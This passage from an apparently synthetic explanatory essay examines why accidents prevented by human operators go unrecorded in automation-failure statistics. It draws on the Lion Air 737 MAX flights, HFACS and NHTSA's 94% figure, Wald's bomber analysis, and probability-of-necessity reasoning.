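# Why accidents that operators prevent are missing from the record of automation failures

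## What counts as a save, and how one disappears from the record

Automatic systems fly aircraft, steer cars, dose patients and watch for missiles, usually with a person in charge who can correct or overrule them. Investigators reconstruct failures that kill people and publish what they find, but when the person in charge catches the fault in time, there is often no inquiry and sometimes no written record. The public record of automation failures therefore consists mostly of faults that nobody caught, and counts that compare human with machine error have the same gap. Researchers in aviation, medicine, road safety and military history have tried to estimate what is missing. They have also had to ask whether the people in charge prevented anything, and how often a machine prevents an accident that a person was about to cause.

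On 28 and 29 October 2018, an aircraft operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had the same fault on two consecutive flights, but only the second flight crashed.

### Two flights in one aircraft

The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, which had a new automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail. It acts when a sensor indicates that the main wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left sensor after repeated instrument faults, but the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the fullest account of what followed.

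That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta with two pilots, five flight attendants and 182 passengers. A third pilot, off duty but qualified on the MAX, sat in the cockpit's spare seat. Just after take-off the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain saw that the airspeed readings disagreed, decided his own display was wrong and handed control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain concluded that the stabilizer was moving on its own and used the cut-out switches, which disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched the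 motor off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

According to KNKT, the crew needed about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, to find this solution. Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, by pulling on the column and then trimming away the load. Neither Lion Air crew trimmed as consistently as Boeing had assumed. Investigating a success can thus show how narrow the margin was, as well as record that the crew succeeded.

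In Jakarta the captain recorded disagreements between the airspeed readings and between the altitude readings in the maintenance log, along with a warning light for the system that gives the control column its feel. He left out the shaking of the column, which he took for a by-product of the other faults. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the use of the cut-out switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Working from this entry, an engineer flushed the left air-pressure lines, ran a test and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting procedures for the logged faults did not include measuring the sensor's angle.

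Less than eight hours after that landing, a different crew took off on Flight 610 with the same fault. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS with the electric trim switch, but the crew did not use the cut-out switches. The flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose nose-up inputs were too short. About a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

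KNKT lists the sparse log entry among nine contributing factors because it deprived the engineers in Jakarta and the next crew of information. The committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told reporters that avoiding any one of the nine might have prevented the accident, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. If he is right, a full account of how the first crew succeeded might have prevented it.

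### Accidents, near misses, interventions and saves

Everyday speech runs several kinds of event together. The distinctions that matter here are these:

- Accident: an event that kills or seriously injures someone, or that destroys or badly damages a vehicle or plant.
- Incident: a lesser event that affects safety or could have affected it. Aviation rules single out the "serious incident", whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident.
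- Near miss: an event that could have become an accident but did not, through recovery or luck.
- Intervention: any action by which an operator corrects, overrides or takes over from automation, whether or not it prevented an accident.
- Save: an operator's action without which an accident would have happened, other things being equal.
- Machine save: a case in which an automatic device prevents an accident after a human error or another fault.

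An intervention counts as a save only if it prevents an accident that would otherwise have happened. The captain of Flight 610 intervened every few seconds for several minutes, and the aircraft still crashed. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had a similar sensor fault and used the same cut-out switches that had worked for the first Lion Air crew, but they could not trim by hand, and their aircraft crashed too. Other interventions are not saves because no accident would have happened without them, as when an operator overrides a machine that was working properly, or stops a fault that would have cleared by itself or that a later check would have caught.

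Calling an action a save is a claim about what would have happened if the operator had not acted. The evidence that the crew's action on 28 October was a save is strong, though not conclusive, and few claimed saves have nearly as much support. When the captain restored power to the stabilizer, the fault came back, and the aircraft's next flight, Flight 610, on which nobody cut the power, crashed into the sea. However, the captain on 28 October had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure, which KNKT thinks may have helped him identify the problem. Flight 610's captain also kept control for several minutes using only the electric trim, so a crew that never touched the cut-out switches might conceivably have landed.

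It is less clear who saved the flight. Levin and Suhartono (2019), in *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737*, cited two people familiar with the investigation who said that the off-duty pilot had diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. KNKT credits him with the warning about the dive and the captain with the decision to disable the system. The difference matters because an airliner of this type normally flies with two pilots. If the third was essential, the flight is weak evidence of what an ordinary crew would have done.

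### From event to record

An event that stops short of an accident has to go through several steps before anyone can count it. Someone must notice it, think it worth reporting and file a report. An analyst must then classify it correctly, and someone must publish it or at least enter it in a searchable database. With the first Lion Air flight, problems arose at nearly every step.

Noticing a save is hard because much of an operator's useful work consists of small corrections made before anything looks wrong. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA memorandum by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), observes that pilots and controllers make countless correct judgments every day, that these often prevent accidents, and that hardly anyone collects data on them. Lion Air's pilots knew they had an emergency, but they did not see its cause. The MAX was supposed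 to display a message when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error kept the message from working on aircraft without an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT believes the crew would most likely have written the message down if it had appeared.

The next filter is the operator's own view of what deserves a report. The captain's theory was that the airspeed fault had caused the column to shake, which would have made it unnecessary to report the shaking separately. Operators also told Holbrook and colleagues that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, which is a broader obstacle to reporting.

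But reluctance to report does not explain what happened at Lion Air. Besides the log entry, the captain filed an electronic safety report that night. In it he mentioned the unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and a trim system "running to the wrong direction", and said the flight had landed safely. He also contacted the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia.

The event was lost at the classification stage. The duty management pilot thought it was a routine technical problem and did not ask for details. The safety department did not process reports outside office hours, and it acknowledged this one at about 08:30, roughly two hours after the crash. KNKT later concluded that the flight had met the definition of a serious incident, which KNKT would have been obliged to investigate. Nobody at the airline reached that conclusion during the night, when it could have kept the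 aircraft on the ground.

Even the published account of the save came out in stages. Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018) summarised the preliminary findings of November 2018, which included the captain's cross-check of the displays, his urgency call, three checklists and a safe landing. The following March, South China Morning Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Boeing 737 MAX 8* reported that those findings had left out the third pilot. He appears in the final report of October 2019, a year after the event.

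A little arithmetic shows how quickly such losses add up. Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances that a save passes each of the five steps, given that it has passed the ones before. The fraction that reaches the record is then

*r* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every step lets through four saves in five, *r* is about 0.33, and two saves are missing for each one on record. If every step lets through half, *r* is about 0.03, and 31 are missing. These values are only illustrations, but a count of reports cannot by itself give the number of saves, because moderate disagreement about each step produces very large disagreement about the total. *r* also probably varies between saves. An operator who corrects a fault early and smoothly leaves everyone else less to notice, so narrow escapes are probably overrepresented in the record.

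### What an accident sets in motion

An accident bypasses most of these filters. It leaves wreckage and bodies, relatives want an explanation, and insurers and courts need to know who is liable. The law also requires an investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, Indonesia was responsible for the inquiry into Flight 610, and Australia appointed a representative to it (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Investigators from the United States and Singapore also took part. A search team recovered the data recorder's memory from the Java Sea on 1 November, three days after the crash, and the cockpit voice recorder's in January. KNKT eventually set out 89 findings.

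The first flight can also be described in such detail because of this inquiry. The data recorder held about 69 hours of operation, covering 19 flights, and the flight from Denpasar was the second to last. Had the aircraft stayed in service, data from newer flights would eventually have overwritten the record of that flight unless someone had copied it. The voice recording covered only about two hours, on the morning of the accident, so the account of what the three pilots said to each other the evening before seems to rest on their own recollection.

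Outsiders, too, took an interest in the successful crew only after the other crew had died. Roger Cox, a retired investigator with the US National Transportation Safety Board, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. The first public use of the earlier crew's success was to make the later crew's failure look worse. In a statement to ABC News, carried by Good Morning America, Boeing pointed out that the pilots of the previous flight had switched off the stabilizer trim within minutes.

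### The two questions

Missing saves make it hard to estimate the catch rate, the fraction of faults of a given kind that someone or something stops before they cause an accident. A sensor fault falsely activated MCAS on three flights described here, and one crew succeeded in stopping it. These flights can't give a useful estimate of the catch rate, because the success became known through one of the failures. If a crew elsewhere met the same fault, stopped it and logged an airspeed problem, their flight would not be counted. Boeing gave KNKT a list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the column shaker had activated, and the only MAX flight on it is the one from Denpasar. This is some evidence against a large number of hidden cases, but it is weak if the list depends on what crews report, since the Denpasar captain had told the engineers nothing about the shaker.

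Holbrook and colleagues argue that adding the missing saves could change the comparison between people and machines. Planners have used the large share of accidents attributed to human error to justify a smaller role for people, without data on what those people prevent. The memorandum describes this as a significant and largely unrecognized risk. The warning is sound, but it does not establish whether a complete count would favor people or machines. Some of the interventions that operators remember as saves will have prevented nothing. Machine saves also go uncounted, and a pilot may have even less reason to record a mistake that an automatic device has just corrected. The memorandum's purpose was to document what people contribute to safety, so evidence of what machines contribute has to come from other sources.

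## What accident statistics count and what they leave out

Two accident statistics often come up in arguments over whether people or machines are the weaker part of a system. In aviation, human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of accidents. On American roads, drivers are usually said to cause 94% of crashes. Both figures originally came with conditions that people often leave out when they cite them. Even with those conditions restored, neither figure is enough to tell whether removing the human would make flying or driving safer.

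### Human error in aviation accidents

The aviation range appears in two reports to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the same two researchers. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) gives it for all civil and military aviation accidents. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) repeats it, citing three earlier publications rather than a count of its own. According to Holbrook and colleagues, planners rely on the top of this range, "up to 80%".

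The range's meaning depends on how accidents are sorted. Wiegmann and Shappell contrast accidents attributable "solely to mechanical failure" with those attributable "at least in part to human error". Under that rule, if an engine fails and the crew then shuts down the wrong engine, the accident is counted under human error, although both failures were needed to cause it. A count of accidents due at least in part to a machine would include the same accident, so the human and machine shares could add up to well over 100%.

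The share of accidents involving human error can also rise while pilots improve. According to Wiegmann and Shappell, accidents caused by mechanical failure alone fell markedly over 40 years, while those involving human error fell much more slowly. Suppose mechanical accidents drop from 50 a year to 10, and those involving human error drop from 50 to 40. The share involving human error then rises from 50% to 80%.

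The tool that the two researchers offered for sorting errors is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which began as a method for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It follows the psychologist James Reason in looking behind the last mistake for older weaknesses in the organisation, and it has four levels:

- Unsafe acts: errors and violations by the crew. A decision error is a plan that the crew carried out as intended but that did not suit the situation. A skill-based error is a slip in a practised routine, such as a skipped checklist item. A perceptual error is a misjudgment of, say, height or distance in poor visibility. Violations are wilful departures from the rules.
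- Preconditions for unsafe acts: for example fatigue, illness or poor coordination within the crew.
- Unsafe supervision: inadequate training, badly planned crew pairings, known problems that a supervisor left alone.
- Organizational influences: budgets, company culture, schedules and time pressure.

To test HFACS on civil aviation, Wiegmann and Shappell studied accidents of scheduled US carriers from 1990 to 1996 in which the crew had played at least some part. They excluded accidents due solely to catastrophic failure, maintenance error or unavoidable weather. This left 119 accidents, for which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had identified 319 human causes. An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot independently assigned each cause to a category, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before discussion, corrected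 for chance, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. That is good by the usual standard.

The study selected only accidents that involved the crew, so it can't show how causes split between humans and machines. The agreement between coders shows that two people can apply the categories in much the same way. Because the coders added no causes of their own, their agreement isn't evidence that the NTSB had found the right ones. Only 16% of the accidents had a recorded cause at the supervisory or organizational level. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest that such causes may matter less in airlines than Reason's theory implies, or that investigators may rarely identify them. They add that a broken part leaves physical evidence, whereas evidence about why a person erred is "qualitative and elusive".

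HFACS has categories only for failures, so if a pilot makes two mistakes and recovers from five other problems on the same flight, it records only the two mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues found a related weakness in existing schemes for classifying operators' behavior, which tend to judge behavior as good or bad by its outcome.

### The driver as "critical reason"

The road figure does come from a count. At the request of Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent researchers to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. They listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to arrive before the police had cleared the road. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, and at least one light passenger vehicle was damaged badly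 enough to need towing. These rules excluded cases in which a driver skidded but recovered in time to avoid a crash.

The researchers interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and reduced each crash to a simplified chain of events. The "critical event" was whatever made the collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. The "critical reason" was the immediate reason for that event, often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally assigned only one critical reason to each crash. They listed everything else, from rain to worn tires, as associated factors, without judging whether those factors had contributed. NHTSA acknowledged that a single reason per crash "can be subjective".

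NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page fact sheet, made the results famous. Using a weighted sample of 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.2 million nationwide, the agency attributed the critical reason to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes (plus or minus 2.2 points), to the vehicle in 2%, and to the environment in 2%. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

One of NHTSA's examples shows how the rule classifies a crash with several causes. A woman driving a pickup truck on a wet, curving highway downshifted and accelerated to pass a minivan. The rear of the truck slipped, and the truck spun into a concrete barrier and then into the minivan. Its rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate vehicle deficiency, but it recorded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions", and listed the tires as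 an associated factor. Similarly, when another driver turned left across the path of an oncoming car that she could barely see because of headlight glare, the crash was recorded as a misjudged gap.

The researchers attributed some crashes to causes other than the driver. In another example, a woman on an unfamiliar route drove through a stop sign that leaves and branches covered completely. She was thinking about an appointment, and the researchers listed inattention as an associated factor, but they recorded the obscured sign as the critical reason. Still, in most vehicles in the survey, a person made every decision up to the impact, so a rule based on the last failure will usually assign the crash to that person. Vehicle faults were also harder to find. According to the NHTSA fact sheet, the researchers did no detailed inspections and mostly judged vehicles by looking at them from outside,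 so the 2% may underrepresent internal faults.

NHTSA's main warning, placed next to the definition, is that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. Many people still read it that way. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019), a newspaper column, ran under a headline that put the driver "at fault" in 94% of crashes. In testimony filed with Maine's legislature along with the fact sheet, a resident argued against vehicle safety inspections because mechanical failure caused only 2% of accidents, but the survey he relied on had not inspected the vehicles in detail. According to Green's *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, even NHTSA's own website once attributed 94% of serious crashes to human error in order to promote automated vehicles.

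### Critics and defenders of the 94%

Marc Green, a human factors specialist, objects mainly to the sorting rule. He thinks the coders blamed the driver whenever the driver had the last chance to avoid the crash, even if few real drivers would have managed it. He may well be right about some cases, but "last chance" is his paraphrase of NHTSA's definition, which refers to the last failure. The case of the hidden stop sign also shows that coders could excuse a driver who missed something. Green suspects the agency of inflating the figure to enlarge its budget, but he offers no evidence, and NHTSA itself printed the warning that its critics now quote.

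Green's stronger evidence concerns a 1979 Indiana study that attributed 92.6% of accidents to driver error. David Shinar, one of its researchers, later complained that people cited it for the wrong reasons. The study had identified behaviors without which the accident would not have happened, and in Shinar's words it "never purported to say that these are the cause". Green also cites an analysis by Holden (2009) of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which attributed the accident to a person. The sample is small, but it suggests that the habit of attributing accidents to people extends beyond one road survey.

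Others object to how the figure is used. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum, director of the street-safety campaign group Vision Zero Network, argues that the "myth" keeps communities from adopting effective policies and street designs. According to Green, Jennifer Homendy criticised NHTSA's use of the number on similar grounds as chair of the NTSB, arguing that if the driver is the whole problem, transport departments have nothing to fix.

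Some safety campaigners also defend the figure. *NHTSA Study* (2015), a post on a blog that opposes calling crashes "accidents", welcomed it as support for the view that human behavior is responsible for the vast majority of them. If different behavior by the driver would have prevented nine crashes in ten, then improving drivers' behavior could prevent many crashes. Green himself accepts that drivers cause many accidents and perhaps most. But new tires might also have prevented the pickup crash, and a shield against glare might have prevented the left-turn crash. The 94% is at best the share of crashes that a better driver could have avoided, and it doesn't show what would happen with no driver at all.

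### Two worlds with the same tally

Even if coders classified every accident correctly, the tally would still omit the faults that somebody caught. A made-up example shows how much this omission can matter. In World A, the machines are unreliable and the operators are very good at catching the faults. In World B, the machines rarely fail, and the operators catch only half of the faults. People make the same number of errors in both worlds, and the same fraction of those errors gets caught, whether by the person who made the error, a colleague or a machine.

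| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine faults | 1,000 | 20 |
| Fraction that operators catch | 99% | 50% |
| Accidents from machine faults | 10 | 10 |
| Human errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraction caught | 96% | 96% |
| Accidents from human error | 40 | 40 |
| Human share of accidents | 80% | 80% |
| Accidents after removing the human | 1,000 | 20 |

Investigators in both worlds would count 50 accidents and attribute 40 of them, or 80%, to human error. If removing the operators eliminated human errors and the machines kept failing exactly as often, accidents would rise from 50 to 1,000 in World A and fall from 50 to 20 in World B. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show whether removing the operators would increase or reduce accidents.

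In general, let *M* be the number of machine faults and *c* the fraction that operators catch. Let *H* be the number of human errors and *d* the fraction of those that someone or something catches. If every uncaught fault or error leads to one accident, the human share is

*s* = *H*(1 − *d*) / [*H*(1 − *d*) + *M*(1 − *c*)].

Without the operators there are *M* accidents, because nobody stops a machine fault any more. Removing them therefore reduces accidents only if

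*Mc* < *H*(1 − *d*).

Operators prevent 990 accidents in World A and 10 in World B, while human error causes 40 in each.

The condition becomes simpler when one divides the number of accidents after the removal by the number before it:

accidents after / accidents before = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *c*).

This gives 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 for World A and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for World B. The ratio is below 1 exactly when *c* is smaller than *s*. With a human share of 80%, removing the human reduces accidents only if operators catch fewer than 80% of machine faults. A higher human share raises this threshold, which makes removal easier to justify. The tally provides the human share, but the operators' actual catch rate has to come from another source.

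Accident counts alone are not enough to decide whether to remove the human operator. Investigators have two counts, 10 accidents from machine faults and 40 from human errors, but four unknowns: the number of machine faults, the number of human errors, and the fraction of each that is caught. The 10 machine-fault accidents fit any number of machine faults *M* from 10 upwards, with a catch rate of 1 − 10/*M*. Likewise, the 40 human-error accidents could come from 1,000 errors of which 96% are caught, or from 80 errors of which half are. The decision doesn't require knowing the number of human errors, since only the 40 accidents matter, but it does require knowing the number of machine faults.

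The example's result depends on its assumptions, and relaxing them can weaken or strengthen the case for keeping operators. If a backup layer would stop a fraction *b* of the machine faults in the operator's absence, the number of accidents after the removal is *M*(1 − *b*), and World A would be safer without operators if *b* exceeded 95%. The same holds if more than 950 of the 1,000 faults would have cleared up by themselves. Most of the operators' 990 catches would then have prevented nothing, and the 99% catch rate, though accurate, would overstate their contribution to safety. On the other hand, some human error would remain without operators, because people still design the machine, maintain it and decide where to use it. Any accidents they cause must be added to *M*.

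### When a missed fault becomes an operator's error

An operator could, at least in principle, have caught each of the ten machine-fault accidents in each world. An investigator can therefore describe any of them as a machine failure or as an operator's failure to intervene. If coders file six of the ten as failures to intervene, the number attributed to humans rises from 40 to 46 and the human share from 80% to 92%, though nothing else about the world has changed. If coders reclassify a fraction *f* of the machine-fault accidents, the reported human share rises from *s* to *s* + *f*(1 − *s*), here 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92.

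The error carries over into predictions. Suppose an analyst in World B has good independent evidence that operators catch half of all machine faults. The analyst would infer eight faults from the four machine-fault accidents left on file, and so would predict eight accidents once the operators have gone, when there would actually be 20.

In the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, the automation wrongly commanded the nose down and the crew did not use the cut-out switches. The crash would count both in a tally of accidents due at least in part to human error and in a tally of those due at least in part to a machine. If a coder had to assign it a single critical reason, it could go in either category, depending on whether the coder took the last failure to be the automatic nose-down commands or the crew's response.

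A failure to intervene is sometimes a real error. If the fault was obvious, the remedy well known and the time ample, it should be counted as operator error. But coders judge this knowing how the event ended, which may affect how obvious the fault seems to have been. Accidents can also be wrongly attributed to machines. Wiegmann and Shappell excluded accidents due solely to maintenance error because they were studying flight crews, so a reader who assumed that machines caused every accident outside their sample would blame machines for mechanics' errors.

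### Wald and the planes that came back

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked on the same kind of problem. He belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which advised the US military. He wanted to estimate how vulnerable different parts of a bomber were, but he could not examine the planes that had been shot down. His memoranda were later published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), and in one of them he works through a hypothetical mission.

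Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes, and that each hit is equally dangerous however many came before it. Let *q* be the chance of surviving one hit. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then what is left of 68/*q* planes hit once, the 29 with two hits are what is left of 29/*q*², and so on. These groups have to add up to all the planes that were hit, which is 400 − 240 = 160:

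68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85, so an average hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

Next he compares each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the surface. In the example, the engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% and has 38.6%. If shells strike evenly over the surface, engine hits are underrepresented because many planes hit in the engine did not return. The chance of surviving an engine hit is (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61. An engine hit is therefore fatal 39% of the time, against 5% for a fuselage hit, even though the fuselage has the most hits on returning planes.

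This works only because Wald knew two things from outside the sample: how many planes had set out, and how hits are spread over a plane, whether or not it returns. He proved that data from the returning planes alone are not enough. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or a hit there may always be fatal, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Wald proposed estimating the spread of hits from what was known about the guns, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they struck.

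Accident statistics have the opposite gap, because they include the accidents and leave out the cases that ended safely. They are ambiguous in the same way, though. When a type of machine fault almost never appears among the accidents, either the machine almost never has that fault, as in World B, or operators nearly always catch it, as in World A. An independent measure of how often the fault arises would let us estimate how often operators catch it, just as the dummy bullets made it possible to estimate how often engine hits brought planes down.

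Holbrook and colleagues open their case for studying successful flights with the popular version of this story, in which Wald takes charge of a project to armor bombers and corrects the initial plan. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds very little evidence for the best parts of it. The memoranda are highly technical and give no advice about armor, and as Casselman understands it, the group answered the questions it received and left decisions to the military. He softens his view in a postscript, because W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, confirmed in a later note that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald's method started from the opposite reasoning. There is no record of whether anyone moved armor as a result, but analysts did use Wald's methods on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

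### The human filter

The two-world example assumed that machine faults stay the same when the human leaves. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, gives a reason to doubt this in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, a blog post of 5 March 2019 excerpted from Kane, Black and Koopman's symposium paper *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). He argues that people filter a machine's operating history by keeping the machine out of situations they sense will go badly, so the history contains few failures from those situations.

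In the post's hypothetical example, automatic emergency braking works poorly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Drivers habitually slow down for such curves, so the system rarely faces this situation, and years of road data show no problem. A developer then installs the same system as the safety backup in a driverless car. The car takes curves as fast as its tires allow, without slowing down when it can't see far ahead, so it will encounter the weakness that drivers had hidden by slowing down.

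In this story, slowing down for the curve kept the fault from arising. No driver had to intervene, so even a complete register of near misses would have no entry for it. In the notation above, this caution changes *M* rather than *c*. If human caution had been preventing *V* further faults, the number of accidents without the human is *M* + *V*. World B, which looked like the clear case for removing people, becomes more dangerous without them once *V* exceeds 30.

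Operators can also add failures to the record. Koopman's post notes that a machine with an operator is exposed to errors that only operators make. Some of the failures in a machine's history happened because a person mishandled it, and those would stop if the person left. The post doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so it gives a reason to distrust *M*, but not to think it is too low.

The vehicle failures in NHTSA's survey, the source of the 94% figure, were things like bald tires and bad brakes on cars that people were driving. A self-driving car can have those faults, and it can also mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. The survey included no faults of that kind because no software was driving the cars. According to the post, software may also handle every situation in which people often crash and still fail in ordinary ones that people manage without thinking. Testing it only against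 human crash statistics would miss those failures. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) extend the criticism to industry safety standards, which they say carry assumptions from human-supervised driving.

One way to count the accidents that operators would have prevented is to run the vehicles without a human, but for rare accidents this takes a great deal of driving. US drivers had about one fatality per 85 million miles in 2016. Koopman calculates that a fleet would have to drive 255 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its average was at least as good. A single death raises the requirement to 403 million miles. These figures apply only if developers make no safety-relevant change to the vehicles along the way.

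### What the tallies are good for

Accident statistics count the errors that nobody caught in time. This is the right count for deciding where the present combination of people and machines needs more protection, because the errors that somebody already catches are not causing the damage. The count becomes misleading only when someone uses it to decide which protection to remove, because it leaves out the accidents that the protection prevents.

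Used in the first way, HFACS revealed patterns among accidents that had each seemed unique. About 60% of the 119 accidents involved at least one skill-based error, 29% a decision error, and 14% a perceptual error. Poor crew coordination was a factor in 29%. The FAA and the airlines had spent heavily on training in teamwork and decision making, yet the rate of accidents involving poor coordination or decision errors had barely changed in seven years. Wiegmann and Shappell suspected that much of the training was done only in the classroom, without practice in the simulator. The share of accidents involving violations rose from 6% in 1990 to 46% in 1996, but with an average of 17 accidents a year, a handful of cases can produce a swing that large.

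The road survey has similar uses. Among the crashes with a driver-related critical reason, 41% involved a recognition error such as inattention or distraction, 33% a decision error such as driving too fast, and 11% a performance error such as overcorrecting. In 36% of all the crashes a vehicle was turning or crossing at an intersection, and in 22% it ran off the edge of the road. NHTSA collected these numbers to help develop and evaluate warning systems and electronic stability control. Another 11% of the crashes began with a vehicle drifting over a lane line, which is a good reason to design a lane-departure warning no matter how many other drivers drifted and corrected themselves.

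## Deciding whether an intervention prevented an accident

The test that separates saves from other interventions resembles the but-for test in law, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. An accident investigator who uses it starts from a known disaster and has to show that changing one thing would have averted it. Someone assessing a save starts from an uneventful flight or shift, with evidence that usually ends when the operator stepped in. They have to show that the fault would have persisted without the action, and that nobody and nothing else would have stopped it.

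Applying the test also requires deciding what "without it" means. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* traces the standard philosophical account to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, one imagines the situation most like the real one in which the action is missing, and asks what would follow. Adding a detail to the imagined situation can change the answer. A match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it in a room without oxygen. Likewise, the answer for the first Lion Air flight may depend on whether the imagined crew does nothing or keeps countering MCAS with the trim switch.

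The test changes the operator's action but leaves the past as it was, including the fault. Collins gives the example of a man who says that if he had jumped out of the window, there would have to have been a safety net, since he isn't crazy. An operator might argue in the same way that they would have ignored an alarm only if it had been harmless, so ignoring it would have been safe. Keeping the fault in place rules out this argument.

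Definitions of near misses are often looser. Van der Schaaf and Kanse, in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, count situations in which an accident "could have happened" without a timely and effective recovery. Operators at a Dutch chemical plant told them what might have followed from errors they had made and then corrected. On average, the operators rated these consequences as serious as those of the incidents the plant's reporting system normally received. These ratings are the operators' own estimates of consequences that did not occur. An operator's recovery from their own error can still pass the strict test, but it is not a reason to keep the operator, because removing the operator would also remove the error.

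### The probability of necessity

Since nobody can observe the alternative, the most that data can offer is a probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the one that matters here, the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out what data can reveal about it. Let *x* mean that the operator intervened and *y* that no accident followed, and let a prime mark the opposite. Then

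PN = P(*y*′ₓ′ | *x*, *y*),

where the subscript stands for the supposition that the operator had not intervened. In words, PN is the probability that an accident would have happened without the intervention, given that the operator intervened and no accident followed. Over many cases, it is the fraction of successful interventions that were saves.

Tian and Pearl show that records of what operators did and what followed put no limits on PN at all. However many interventions an airline logs, the records alone are compatible with every one of them being a save and with none being a save. Two assumptions together are enough to calculate it:

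- Exogeneity, or no confounding: the cases in which operators intervened would, if left alone, have ended in accidents as often as the cases that operators really did leave alone. This fails if operators intervene mainly when the danger is greatest.
- Monotonicity: intervening never causes an accident that would not otherwise have happened. This fails if an operator crashes by overriding a machine that was working properly.

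Let *a*₁ be the accident rate when operators intervene and *a*₀ the rate when they don't. Under both assumptions,

PN = (*a*₀ − *a*₁) / (1 − *a*₁).

Suppose a fault leads to an accident in 10% of cases without an intervention and in 1% of cases with one. PN is then 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%. Intervening removes nine-tenths of the risk, but ten out of eleven interventions that end without an accident prevented nothing, because most faults would have ended harmlessly anyway. Without monotonicity, PN could be anywhere from about 9% to 0.10 / 0.99, or about 10%. For an individual intervention to have more likely than not prevented an accident, roughly half of faults would have to end in accidents when no one intervenes.

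If exogeneity fails, one also needs to know how many accidents there would be if nobody ever intervened. With monotonicity, the formula in terms of counts is

PN = (accidents if nobody intervened − actual accidents) / interventions followed by no accident.

An experiment could supply the missing number, but running one would be unethical when the likely result is a crash, so developers of driverless cars simulate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Other methods narrow the range of values that the data allow. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, uses additional measurements, which for pilots might include altitude and visibility. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of which factors influence which.

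### The catcher and the wall

Many faults that an operator stops would have gone through another check later. Philosophers call this pre-empted prevention, and the standard example comes from a 1995 paper by Michael McDermott. Someone catches a ball flying toward a solid wall with a window behind it, and the question is whether the catch prevented the window from breaking.

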